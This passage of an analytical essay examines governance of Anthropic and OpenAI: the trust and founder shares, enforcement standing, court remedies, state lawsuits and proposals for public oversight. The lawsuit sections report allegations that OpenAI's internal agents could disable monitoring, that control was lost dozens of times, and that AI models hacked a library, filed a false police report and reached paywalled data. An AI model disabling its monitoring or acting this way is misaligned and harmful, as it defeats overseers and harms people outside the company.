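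An employee who goes to work for a competitor loses the Class E stock, and with it a say over the trust. For example, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in protest at a rushed release and joined Google DeepMind would lose her say just when she had the strongest views about the trust, while colleagues who were content to stay would keep theirs.

The founders need employees' support, which constrains them because Anthropic has hired many people who care about safety. This would protect the trust if the founders had lost their staff's confidence, but would protect it much less if staff sided with the founders against the trustees, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board. Anthropic's founders and employees have a lawful procedure for reaching a similar result, so staff would not have to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

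To weaken its guardian, OpenAI would need to persuade elected officials, whereas Anthropic's founders would need to persuade their own colleagues, who are not answerable to the public for their decision. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

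### When fewer than three founders remain

Founder LLC will eventually lose its special vote. If it has fewer than three founders as members for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. When the transition ends, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The founders' control therefore ends about eighteen months after the fifth of the seven founders leaves.

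Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1% even as their number shrinks. If only three were left, two of them could direct it. Zvi expects the founders to be in charge until long after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If he is right, they will have influence over the trust during the period for which Anthropic designed it.

Once the founders' share is gone, holders of Class A stock will elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so that a hostile buyer cannot replace all the stockholders' directors at once. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example of the danger. Twitter's directors could not have refused Musk's very high offer just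 because they thought him unsuited to running a public forum. A buyer of Anthropic would face a board that may weigh such concerns and a trust that still elected most of the directors.

The trust would then be more powerful than it is now, and accountable to even fewer people. Zvi believes it would effectively run Anthropic. The prospectus also provides for the trust's share to end up with someone who is not bound by the mission. The directors would still have to follow Anthropic's public benefit provisions, but the balancing duty leaves them wide discretion.

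### Who can take the trustees to court

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so Delaware law (title 12, section 3556) lets the trust document name an enforcer. In most American states that permit purpose trusts, a court appoints an enforcer only if the document doesn't name one.

As of 2023, Anthropic's trust agreement gave the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held a large enough percentage of the company's equity for long enough, according to the Harvard Law School Forum. Anthropic has since replaced its share structure, so the right to enforce may also have changed. The agreement filed with the prospectus now governs that right.

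If the 2023 rule still applies, the public cannot sue to enforce the trust. Members of the public could buy stock, but a single share would not be enough to let them sue. The public benefit corporation statute sets a $2 million threshold for suing Anthropic's directors, but this threshold does not apply to suits against the trustees. If the agreement required 1% of the equity, a group would need to hold about 130 million shares, which cost $10.8 billion at the offer price, for the required time.

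The two named enforcers also have little reason to act for the public. One is the company. Its board decides whether to sue the trustees, who choose most of the directors. Directors would be reluctant to sue the people who appointed them, and trustees who expected a suit could try to appoint other directors.

Stockholders are more independent of the trustees, but they have a reason to sue only over mistakes that lose them money. Suppose the trustees ignore reports that Anthropic has been cutting its safety tests short, and sales rise as a result. The trustees may have failed in their duty, but stockholders have gained. If the trustees replace three directors to delay a model, and the delay costs $5 billion, stockholders have a strong reason to object. They could argue that the trustees must make sure Anthropic balances three interests, including stockholders' returns, and that the trustees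 neglected those returns.

In a suit of this kind, a judge would decide only whether the trustees had kept to the terms of the trust, so stockholders could not use it to give the trustees orders. Because the trust's purpose is so broad, trustees who had acted honestly and with care would have a good defense. That breadth would also protect trustees who did too little, though hardly anyone would sue them for that.

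Delaware's attorney general can enforce charitable trusts, but Anthropic's is very probably not one. A charitable trust must serve only charitable purposes, while Anthropic's trustees must also consider stockholders' profits. The attorney general could argue that the words "for the long-term benefit of humanity" make the trust charitable in substance, but its stated purpose and its formation under a statute for non-charitable trusts both weaken that argument. Attorneys general in Delaware and elsewhere can still enforce consumer and safety laws against Anthropic, but those laws cover the company's conduct, not whether the trustees fulfill their duties.

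Charity law might apply indirectly to Anthropic's stock. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Boston 25 News. That is roughly 650 million shares, worth about $54 billion at the offer price. If the fund is a charity, an attorney general could supervise how its directors use that wealth. However, Anthropic is giving the fund Class N shares so that it will not vote. Two other charitable funds have a much smaller holding of 4.6 million Class A shares, and they have given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote them.

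The public's role is mostly limited to reading what Anthropic and the trustees publish. Unlike a charity, the trust does not have to file public reports. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) contains twelve pages in which the company assesses its own progress and ends with two pages of commentary from the trustees. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that Anthropic will publish such a report every year and that "we owe the public an honest accounting". This is more than Delaware law requires. The most useful passage in a future report would be one in which the trustees disagreed with the company.

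### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, published in May 2026, objects to mission guardians from an investor's point of view. Its title refers to an arrangement made in 2000, when the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board that largely chose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. Several American states then sold their investments in Unilever. Unilever tried to end the dispute in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company, and the board sued Unilever.

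The owner bore most of the cost of the original decision and could not dismiss the people with authority over the mission. The article argues from this case that guardians in general are agents without principals. In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, who can usually reward the agent for good work and dismiss them for bad work. Stockholders are principals in this sense, though often inattentive ones. A guardian acts for a mission, so there is no principal who can dismiss them.

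The argument applies closely to Anthropic's trust. Suppose three of the five trustees decide that no responsible company sells AI to any army, and they elect directors who cancel military contracts worth $3 billion a year. Other people who care just as much about humanity might think this a serious mistake, because it leaves the work to less careful companies. Anthropic's stated purpose would not settle who was right. The trustees would lose no money, and only their fellow trustees could decline to re-elect them.

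On this view, the power to override the trust sensibly protects investors, who would otherwise have to put their money under the control of people they could not choose or remove. Fortune calls Anthropic's version of this power a "kill switch". The protection may also serve the mission indirectly, since a company needs to raise money to do much safety research at the frontier.

The 2026 structure fits this reading less well than the 2023 one did. In 2023 a supermajority of stockholders could override the Trust. By Zvi's account, the founders and employees now hold that power, so investors who bought Class A shares at the listing have to hope that they will use it when investors would want them to. The founders' large holdings give them some of the same interests as investors, but they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and tell investors that they may sacrifice profits. Investors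 still bought the stock, perhaps because their trust in the founders outweighed their fear of the trustees.

### The case for independence

Anthropic answered the investors' objection in advance. It created the trust because stockholders' powers over directors already push a company towards profit, while people outside the company whom AI might harm or help have no such powers. If investors could dismiss the trustees whenever a decision cost them money, the trustees would add little to the control stockholders already have. By this reasoning, the trust is worth having because it can cost investors money.

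This is a good reply to the proposal that guardians should answer to investors, but not to the observation that guardians have no principal, because they can be independent of investors without being independent of everyone. A judge is independent of the parties to a case, yet a higher court can overturn her decision. No comparable body oversees Anthropic's trustees on the public's behalf, and proposals for publicly chosen trustees are meant to fill that gap.

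The Ben & Jerry's argument is also mostly about guardians who do too much. Trustees who do too little are at least as dangerous to the public and harder to notice. They would leave seats empty, approve whatever the company did and enjoy the prestige of the position. They would cost investors nothing, so no investor would sue them, and the founders and employees would have no reason to overrule them. According to Head Topics, Gadinis expects the trust to hold Anthropic to account on matters such as AI safety only up to a point. The public would learn where that point lies only if the trustees opposed the founders on something expensive, which they have not yet done in public.

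## What courts and officials can order

Someone who has the right to sue and can prove a breach still has to ask for an order that would help the public. Courts have good remedies for misused money but weaker ones for the premature release of an AI model, which is the decision most likely to test OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The remedies in turn

The example of Paul, who holds Ruth's $100,000 in trust for the poor of her town, illustrates most of these remedies. In a charity, the attorney general can generally seek them, as can the few private plaintiffs with standing, such as a fellow trustee. In a business, usually only the company or qualifying stockholders can seek them.

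A court's declaration states what the law requires without ordering anyone to do anything. If two trustees of a trust for the poor disagree about whether students count as poor, either can ask for a declaration. They need to show that the dispute is real, but not that anyone has breached the trust.

An injunction orders someone to do something or stop doing it, and a court can punish disobedience. If Paul is about to lend the money to his brother, the attorney general can ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial. The attorney general will have to show that the case is likely to succeed, that money could not repair the harm later, and that the order would not do more harm than good. California makes this easier for public officials. Its courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant if a statute provides for injunctions and the official shows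 a reasonable probability of winning. The defendant can try to prove otherwise.

If a trustee has lent trust money to a shop that then failed, a court can make the trustee repay the loss. The plaintiff must show that the trustee committed a breach of trust and either caused the loss or profited through that breach. This remedy is poorly suited to an AI system released too early, because the release usually makes money for the company while harming people outside it.

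A court can also order someone who received trust property to return it if they knew about the breach of trust or paid nothing for the property. A buyer who paid a fair price and suspected nothing can keep it.

Unwinding a transaction puts both sides back where they started. The plaintiff must show a serious flaw in the deal, such as fraud or a breach that the other side knew about. If Paul sold a house to his brother, a judge might cancel the sale a month later, but would hesitate if the brother had already divided the house into flats and sold them to strangers. Many investors in OpenAI Group are now in much the same position as those strangers.

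A plaintiff seeking to remove a trustee must generally show dishonesty, unfitness or a serious breach of duty. One bad investment is rarely enough. In California, a fellow director or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director on similar grounds. Delaware sets a stricter test for removing company directors. Its Court of Chancery can remove a director only after a court has found them disloyal or convicted them of a felony related to their duties, and only the company, or a stockholder acting on its behalf, can request it.

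A receiver takes over property and manages it for the court, typically because the managers are stealing, deadlocked or insolvent. A monitor leaves the managers in place and reports on whether they obey the court. The plaintiff must show that a simpler order would not work. In 2024 a jury found that leaders of the National Rifle Association (NRA) had misspent its money. A New York judge barred its former chief executive from paid work for the NRA for ten years, but refused the attorney general's request for a monitor.

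Cy pres lets a court redirect charitable assets to a purpose close to the original one. If Ruth's town had no poor people left, a court might send the money to the poor of the next town. The trustees or the attorney general must show that the original purpose has become impossible, impractical or, in many states, wasteful. OpenAI's purpose is unlikely to become any of these soon. If the directors neglect that purpose, replacing them is a better remedy than changing it.

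Dissolution ends a charity or company. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any Delaware corporation's charter for abusing its powers, so this remedy applies to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Courts reserve it for sustained fraud or lawbreaking. New York's attorney general tried to dissolve the NRA in 2020, but a judge rejected that part of the case in 2022. Dissolving an AI company might not make anyone safer, because its creditors and stockholders would want to sell the models.

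Finally, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can end a charity's tax exemption if insiders profit improperly from its assets or it stops serving mainly charitable purposes. The charity would then owe income tax, leaving less for its beneficiaries. Since 1996 the IRS has also been able to tax the insider 25% of an excessive benefit, and a further 200% if the insider does not correct it in time. Anyone can file a complaint, but the IRS does not have to act on it. Anthropic has no tax exemption, so revocation would not apply to it.

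### Blue Cross of California

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint. WellPoint sold about a fifth of its shares to the public for more than $500 million, and Blue Cross kept the rest. Blue Cross argued that it was still a nonprofit and so did not have to give anything to charity. California's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, at first allowed this. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and the department later insisted that the full value of the assets go to charitable purposes.

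In May 1996 two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received about $1.2 billion in cash and enough WellPoint stock to bring the total above $3 billion. The department did not need a court judgment, because Blue Cross needed its approval to reorganise. The outcome resembled a return of assets combined with cy pres, since wealth from a nonprofit insurer funded grants to improve Californians' health.

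The three-year delay did little damage because WellPoint's shares could still fund the foundations in 1996. Funding a foundation later would not repair three years of harm from an unsafe AI model. Because the settlement also left WellPoint free to operate as an ordinary insurer, it is a weak precedent for having a charity control what OpenAI builds, though a strong one for making OpenAI pay more to charity.

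### The Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, left her lands in Hawaii to a trust that supports the Kamehameha Schools. By the 1990s, estimates of the trust's value ranged from $6 billion to $10 billion, and its five trustees each received around $900,000 a year. In August 1997, five prominent citizens accused the trustees of mismanagement and self-enrichment in a newspaper essay called "Broken Trust". Within days, the governor told the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate.

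Two trustees also sued a third, Lokelani Lindsey, over her interference in the schools and other misconduct. On 6 May 1999 a judge permanently removed her. The next day a second judge temporarily removed four trustees, including Lindsey, and accepted the fifth's resignation. The IRS had threatened to revoke the trust's tax exemption and would not negotiate with the existing trustees, whose conduct was in question. All five had left permanently by the end of the year, and the trust kept its exemption.

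The judges removed the trustees 21 months after the essay appeared, even though the trustees' pay and benefits gave investigators plenty of evidence. Bronster also lost her post over the case when the state senate refused, a week before the removal, to confirm her for a second term. An attorney general who wanted to remove OpenAI Foundation directors over a model release would have a harder case, since directors can approve an unsafe model without profiting personally.

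### A release against the safety committee's advice

Suppose that in March 2027 a safety committee advises OpenAI's board to spend three more months testing a model. Waiting would cost $5 billion in sales, so the board releases the model in April. Suppose also that Anthropic's board rejects the same advice from a similar committee.

Musk waited roughly three months for a ruling on his request for a preliminary injunction, and roughly 21 months passed between his federal complaint and the verdict. Delaware's Court of Chancery can move faster and sometimes hears urgent requests within weeks.

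| Enforcer | Claim | Main obstacle | Remedy | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | None needed | Most members also direct OpenAI Group | Stop the release; replace directors | Days |
| California's attorney general, against OpenAI | Directors put revenue before safety, contrary to the memorandum | Proving their motive | Injunction; in a bad case, removal of Foundation directors | Weeks to months for a temporary order; about two years for a trial |
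| Delaware's attorney general, against OpenAI | Foundation directors failed in their duty to the charity | Deference to directors | Declaration or injunction | Weeks to months; one to two years for a trial |
| A dissenting Foundation director | The same breach of charitable duty | Delaware law may not let a director sue | Injunction; removal if California law applies | Months on standing alone |
| Anthropic's trustees | None needed | Finding out in time; winning a fourth vote on the board | New directors, who can withdraw the model | Days to weeks |
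| Stockholders with enough shares, at either company | Directors failed to balance the required interests | Protection for informed, disinterested decisions | Declaration or injunction, rarely damages | Months; one to three years for a trial |
| Any state's attorney general, against either company | Misleading safety claims or a public nuisance | Proving deception or a threat to the public | Injunction, penalties, repayment | Months; several years for a trial |
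| A person or business that the model harmed | Negligence or a defective product | Proving that the model caused the harm | Damages | Two to five years after the harm |
| An advocacy group, against either company | An unlawful or unfair business practice | Showing its own loss of money or property | Injunction | Months; several years for a trial |

At OpenAI, the committee had the power to stop the release, so a judge would want to know why it only gave advice. Bonta's best claim is under the October 2025 memorandum, which bars OpenAI Group's directors from considering revenue when deciding safety questions. If the minutes listed $5 billion in sales as the directors' reason, he would have strong evidence of a breach without showing how much safety was worth. But a well-advised board would record a reason that serves the mission, and Bonta would then need messages or testimony to prove that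 this reason was a pretext.

Anthropic's directors may openly consider the $5 billion. Stockholders would have a better case if the release broke the law, because Delaware's courts do not protect directors who knowingly break the law for profit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If Anthropic's framework promised to finish these tests before release, releasing without them would violate SB 53 as well as the company's vague promise to humanity.

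Only California's attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.02% of what the company gained by not waiting. The attorney general could also argue that breaking SB 53 is an unlawful business practice and seek an injunction on that basis.

### Why a judge might refuse

Courts usually presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith, which lawyers call the business judgment rule. Judges have seldom run companies, and they see a decision only after its results are known. If they punished every risk that turned out badly, directors would take too few risks. This reasoning is persuasive when stockholders bear the losses, since they chose to invest and can spread their money across many companies, but less so when the losses fall on outsiders who never chose the risk, such as a hospital.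 Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations protects directors' decisions about how to balance competing interests no matter who bears the losses, so legislators would have to amend it to make that distinction.

The rule can also favor a board that hears a warning over one that never asked for advice. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. An AI company's directors who overruled their safety committee could cite the committee as proof that they had such a system. But the committee's written advice would hurt the company in a negligence case, because it would help show the company could have foreseen the harm.

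The companies' purposes are too broad to help a judge much in deciding how much testing was enough, and each side could hire an expert who sincerely supported its view. If a company had a specific duty, such as finishing the tests named in a published framework, the judge could check whether the company had met it.

A court order may also come too late to prevent harm. If the company runs the model on its own computers, a judge can have it withdrawn within hours. But the judge cannot undo a cyberattack that someone has already designed with it, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people will still have copies. The best time to sue is therefore before release, but that is when outsiders are least likely to know about the plan. If a judge took three months to rule, as in Musk's case, the ruling would arrive when the missing tests should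 have ended.

Judges are reluctant to run companies. A company ordered to "develop AI safely" would not know what might count as contempt of court. A judge could more easily order it to complete four named tests and keep the model offline until an independent expert had reviewed the results. Even then, the company might replace the model within months, and the parties would return to court to argue over whether the order covered the new one.

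### Claims open to people who are not beneficiaries

Many people who have no right to enforce an AI company's mission can still sue the company, but they generally have to show that they were harmed. Suppose criminals use the model released in April to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue for negligence and use the committee's advice as evidence. If a court treated the model as a product, the hospital could also argue that the model was defective, which does not always require proof of carelessness. Either way, the hospital would have to show that the early release caused the attack, and the company would reply that the criminals could have used another model.

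*May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025) describes a federal ruling in Florida that treated a Character.AI chatbot as a product. The case concerned a teenager who killed himself after becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The ruling only let the suit proceed, and Dinçer's organisation helped bring it. San Francisco's court has grouped similar claims against OpenAI under a February 2026 order (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The twelve cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026). In Florida, OpenAI is trying to have suits over a 2025 university shooting dismissed, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

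Damages compensate people after they are harmed, and the prospect of paying them may make a company more careful. They are less useful against a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

Officials can act earlier through the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or property. In November, Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he wants an injunction, the return of money and profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

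The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted, the Foundation and OpenAI Group would owe $400,000 between them. If it found that OpenAI had misled 10 million Californians and counted each person as a violation, each defendant could owe up to $25 billion. The injunction probably matters more to the public. Associated Press reports an allegation that OpenAI's internal agents could disable monitoring, and an order to fix a fault like that would be specific enough to enforce. Anthropic could face a similar suit. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining both companies.

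Other states have asked for broader orders. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group under the state's consumer protection law and common law. On 28 September he asked a court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would add safeguards before resuming. The judge may therefore feel less urgency to rule, although the pause is voluntary and OpenAI can end it at any time.

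Eight more states, including Arizona, Kansas and West Virginia, announced separate suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which come from the same outside lawyers. The states want penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A court that granted the order would have to decide which values count and what evidence of alignment is enough.

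Nuisance cases can also take many years. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, other California cities and counties joined the suit, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

### The advocacy groups' suit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want the court to stop the companies from developing and releasing new advanced models. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

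A coalition of nonprofits sued AI companies under California's unfair competition law. The nonprofits do not claim to be beneficiaries of any company's mission. They argue that the companies' practices are unlawful because they create a public nuisance. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general who represents the coalition, says in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* that it is "patently illegal" for a company to release products it knows are unsafe.

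Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy. The time must serve a mission the group already had, and time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. Heat Initiative might qualify if its staff had put aside a campaign on social media so that they could help parents deal with chatbots.

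The complaint's best evidence is of harm that has already happened. Besides the Hugging Face attack, it cites an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and access to paywalled Georgia vote data. News reports cited in its footnotes attribute the last two to Anthropic's models. A judge could use such incidents to justify an order about how companies test and monitor agents.

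These incidents are much weaker grounds for a freeze on all new advanced models. The complaint relies heavily on executives' warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". That estimate is about AI as a whole and does not show that Anthropic's next model will hurt anyone. Treating it as an admission might also discourage executives from sharing such estimates. The groups can reply that waiting for proof makes no sense if the harm might be human extinction. A judge may still prefer to leave that choice to legislators, and California's courts can decline unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy.

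The groups sued five companies at once, which at least answers OpenAI's objection that Bonta's suit singles it out. But a freeze would not bind developers outside the case, including those in China. Investors do not seem to have expected a freeze. The reporter Andrew Moran notes that Anthropic's shares opened well above their offer price a week after the groups sued.

The case had barely begun by December, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss it, arguing that it fails even if every allegation is true. If it survives, the groups could demand internal safety records and question executives under oath. They are more likely to get those records than a freeze.

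## Ways to give the public a direct say

An enforcer checks whether a company broke a limit, while directing a company involves choosing among lawful options. For example, an AI company that has properly tested a system for designing medicines may release it to everyone, offer it only to hospitals at first, or hold it back for a year. If the directors had hidden bad test results, an attorney general or a stockholder might have a case. But if they tested the system honestly and decided to start with hospitals, no court will make them choose differently, however many people would have preferred another option.

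An enforcer with enough leverage can also influence some of a company's decisions. In what the California Department of Justice calls "extensive negotiations", Attorney General Rob Bonta got OpenAI to promise to stay in California, although its charitable purpose never required it to.

The public has no vote at OpenAI or Anthropic, since the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. Buying Anthropic's stock gives the public little more say. Whitehead observes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that founders who keep control with a minority of the equity in effect silence public investors.

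### What the AI Now study found

A public vote would matter less if existing legal forms already made companies behave differently. Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute, published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, examines whether they do by comparing the legal structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' conduct. She can also compare OpenAI's conduct under different structures, because it was first a nonprofit, then a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and is now a charity in control of a public benefit corporation.

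Lévesque concludes that all three companies end up putting money first. Figures she cites from Anthropic's prospectus show the financial pressure, with an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announced the study, adds that going public will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, reached a compatible result in July 2026 when it graded developers on safety and gave none of them above a C+. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI have a public purpose in their founding documents, while Google DeepMind and Meta are part of ordinary corporations.

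Neither comparison can establish what the legal forms achieved, because nobody can observe Anthropic without its trust. If the trustees had privately talked the company out of a risky release, outsiders would not have known. Three companies are also a small sample, and pressures common to all of them could hide a modest difference. Anthropic's new share structure took effect only with the listing, so the study could not test it. Still, anyone who claims that these forms strongly affect conduct should be able to point to a difference, and so far there is little evidence of one.

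Lévesque ends with tools that civil society could use, including shareholder activism and listed companies' duties under securities law. Campaigners who own Anthropic stock can press the directors at the annual meeting, but the founders can defeat any resolution. Investors can sue over misleading statements, which gives a company a reason to keep its promises but also to make them vaguer. These tools may influence a company's decisions, but they do not let the public make any of them.

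### Six proposals

| Proposal | Who would hold the power | Obstacle it removes | Type of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider standing, with legal fees paid | Any resident or nonprofit that the law admits | No right to sue, and no money to do it | Enforcing |
| An independent enforcer | An outside body named in the company's charter or trust agreement | Enforcers with a financial stake | Enforcing |
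| A dedicated regulator | Officials whom a government appoints | Attorneys general with too few staff | Mostly enforcing |
| Elected or publicly nominated directors | People chosen by voters or outside organisations | Guardians who choose their own successors | Directing |
| A citizens' assembly | Residents chosen by lot | Voters with no time to study the question | Directing or advising |
| A state-held special share | A government | No public vote in the company | Directing, usually by veto |

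### Wider standing and paid lawyers

A legislature could let any resident, or any nonprofit with a record of work on AI safety, sue over a breach of an AI company's public purpose. American law already offers some outsiders the kind of incentive that Tallarita recommends. Whistleblowers who sue on the federal government's behalf under the False Claims Act usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

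Paying lawyers a percentage of the money recovered works badly for AI safety, because a suit that delays a release recovers none. The losing company would have to pay the lawyers' fees instead, and ordinary fees might be too low. If a suit costs $20 million to bring and has an even chance of success, lawyers who are paid only when they win need $40 million to break even, so the law would have to promise them about double the cost of their work.

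Such a reward would also attract rivals and people hoping for a quick settlement. The relator system reduces this risk by letting the attorney general screen each case, so one compromise would keep the screening but guarantee fees to relators who win. France limits the remedy instead. Any interested person can ask a judge to stop a company that neglects its social purpose from calling itself a *société à mission*, the French label for a business with such a purpose. Losing the label is too mild a penalty to attract many opportunists, but it probably wouldn't stop a company from going ahead with a profitable release.

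Giving the public standing to sue would not help much if the law stayed the same. A member of the public who sued Anthropic's directors for balancing competing interests badly would still have to overcome Delaware's protection for informed and disinterested decisions.

### An independent enforcer

A company can also give oversight to one outside body. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI, proposes in *Shared Code* that a company issue a "golden share" to an organisation committed to the company's values. The holder could intervene if the company violated its mission in specified ways.

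Anthropic could do something similar under existing law, because Delaware lets a purpose trust name its own enforcer. If the trust agreement named a university law clinic, for example, the clinic could sue trustees who left board seats empty. The clinic would need a secure budget. An endowment of $500 million, less than 0.05% of Anthropic's value at the offer price, would yield $20 million a year at a 4% return.

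The arrangement fails if the company can choose a friendly enforcer or cut off the enforcer's funding. Secrecy can also make it useless. Tallarita recalls that DeepMind agreed to join Google in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its most advanced work. Google never published the board's membership, so the public could not judge whether the board did anything. A credible enforcer would need published terms, a fixed period in office and successors whom the company does not pick.

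Tallarita also explains why even a well-designed enforcer has limited power. No contract can specify in advance whom the company should hire as its next chief executive or how it should weigh safety against sales in a particular case, so the board must keep wide discretion. An enforcer can police named violations, such as skipping a promised test, but the directors will still make most of the important decisions.

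### A regulator for companies with a purpose

Britain has had a regulator for community interest companies, which are businesses with a public purpose, since 2005. More than 30,000 of these companies now exist. A government minister appoints the regulator. Before registering a company, the regulator decides whether a reasonable person might think the company's activities benefit the community. Each company then files a yearly public report on its work for the community and how it consulted the people affected.

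Anyone can complain to the regulator without needing legal standing. If a company neglects its purpose or its directors misbehave, the regulator can investigate, sue in the company's name, replace directors or ask a court to close the company down. These powers are broader than those any single official has over Anthropic.

The British system would not transfer easily to a company of that size. Most community interest companies are small, and their regulator must by law intervene only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in this type of company. A small office that is used to reviewing reports from organisations such as village shops could not judge whether a laboratory had tested a new model properly. Community interest companies must also lock most of their assets into community use, and those with shares can generally pay out no more than 35% of their distributable profits as dividends.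 Investors who put $81.3 billion into Anthropic's offering would probably not have accepted those terms.

#### The California ballot proposals

California's voters can pass laws directly, and campaigners tried to use this power in 2026 to create regulators for AI companies. Ballotpedia (2025) reports that one initiative came from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and Poornima Ramarao, whose son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI and died in 2024. It would have created a board of seven appointed members to regulate certain research nonprofits that had become businesses or transferred charitable assets to businesses, as well as the businesses involved. According to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026), the board could have defined these organisations' continuing charitable obligations.

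The board could also have reversed conversions that took place on or after 1 January 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. CANI evidently had OpenAI in mind. But the state official already responsible for charities had just agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Supporters wanted the board to reverse it, but doing so a year later would have upset investors who had relied on the official's decision.

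Alexander Oldham, who had no experience of political campaigns, filed two more initiatives on the same day. One would have let a state commission slow or stop a model's development if commissioners suspected a catastrophic risk to Californians, according to CalMatters (2026). The other would have required certain companies to get a commission's approval before substantially expanding their AI systems' capabilities. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* quotes the official summary, which limits this requirement to AI companies incorporated as public benefit corporations or nonprofits "under California law". Read literally, that wording would have excluded both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are Delaware companies.

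Oldham withdrew both proposals in February 2026. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reports that he blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". OpenAI had discovered that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, and it asked California's campaign finance watchdog to investigate his connections. Oldham called the family link a coincidence and said he had written the measures himself with help from chatbots. Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the measures and also opposed them.

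OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing whether a competitor was behind a law aimed at it. But Oldham said he had only wanted to raise awareness, and he could not have afforded the campaign. A measure of this kind needed 546,651 signatures, which typically cost millions of dollars to collect.

CANI's measure to undo OpenAI's restructuring does not appear to have reached the ballot either. None of the first five propositions in the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026) for November concerns AI.

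### Elected directors

The public could have more influence over OpenAI or Anthropic if it chose some of the people who run them. Anthropic's trustees could agree to fill one of their five places from a list drawn up by scientific academies or consumer groups, and the OpenAI Foundation could do the same with a seat on its board. Nomination would be cheap and quick, but whoever chose the nominating organisations would in effect decide who speaks for the public.

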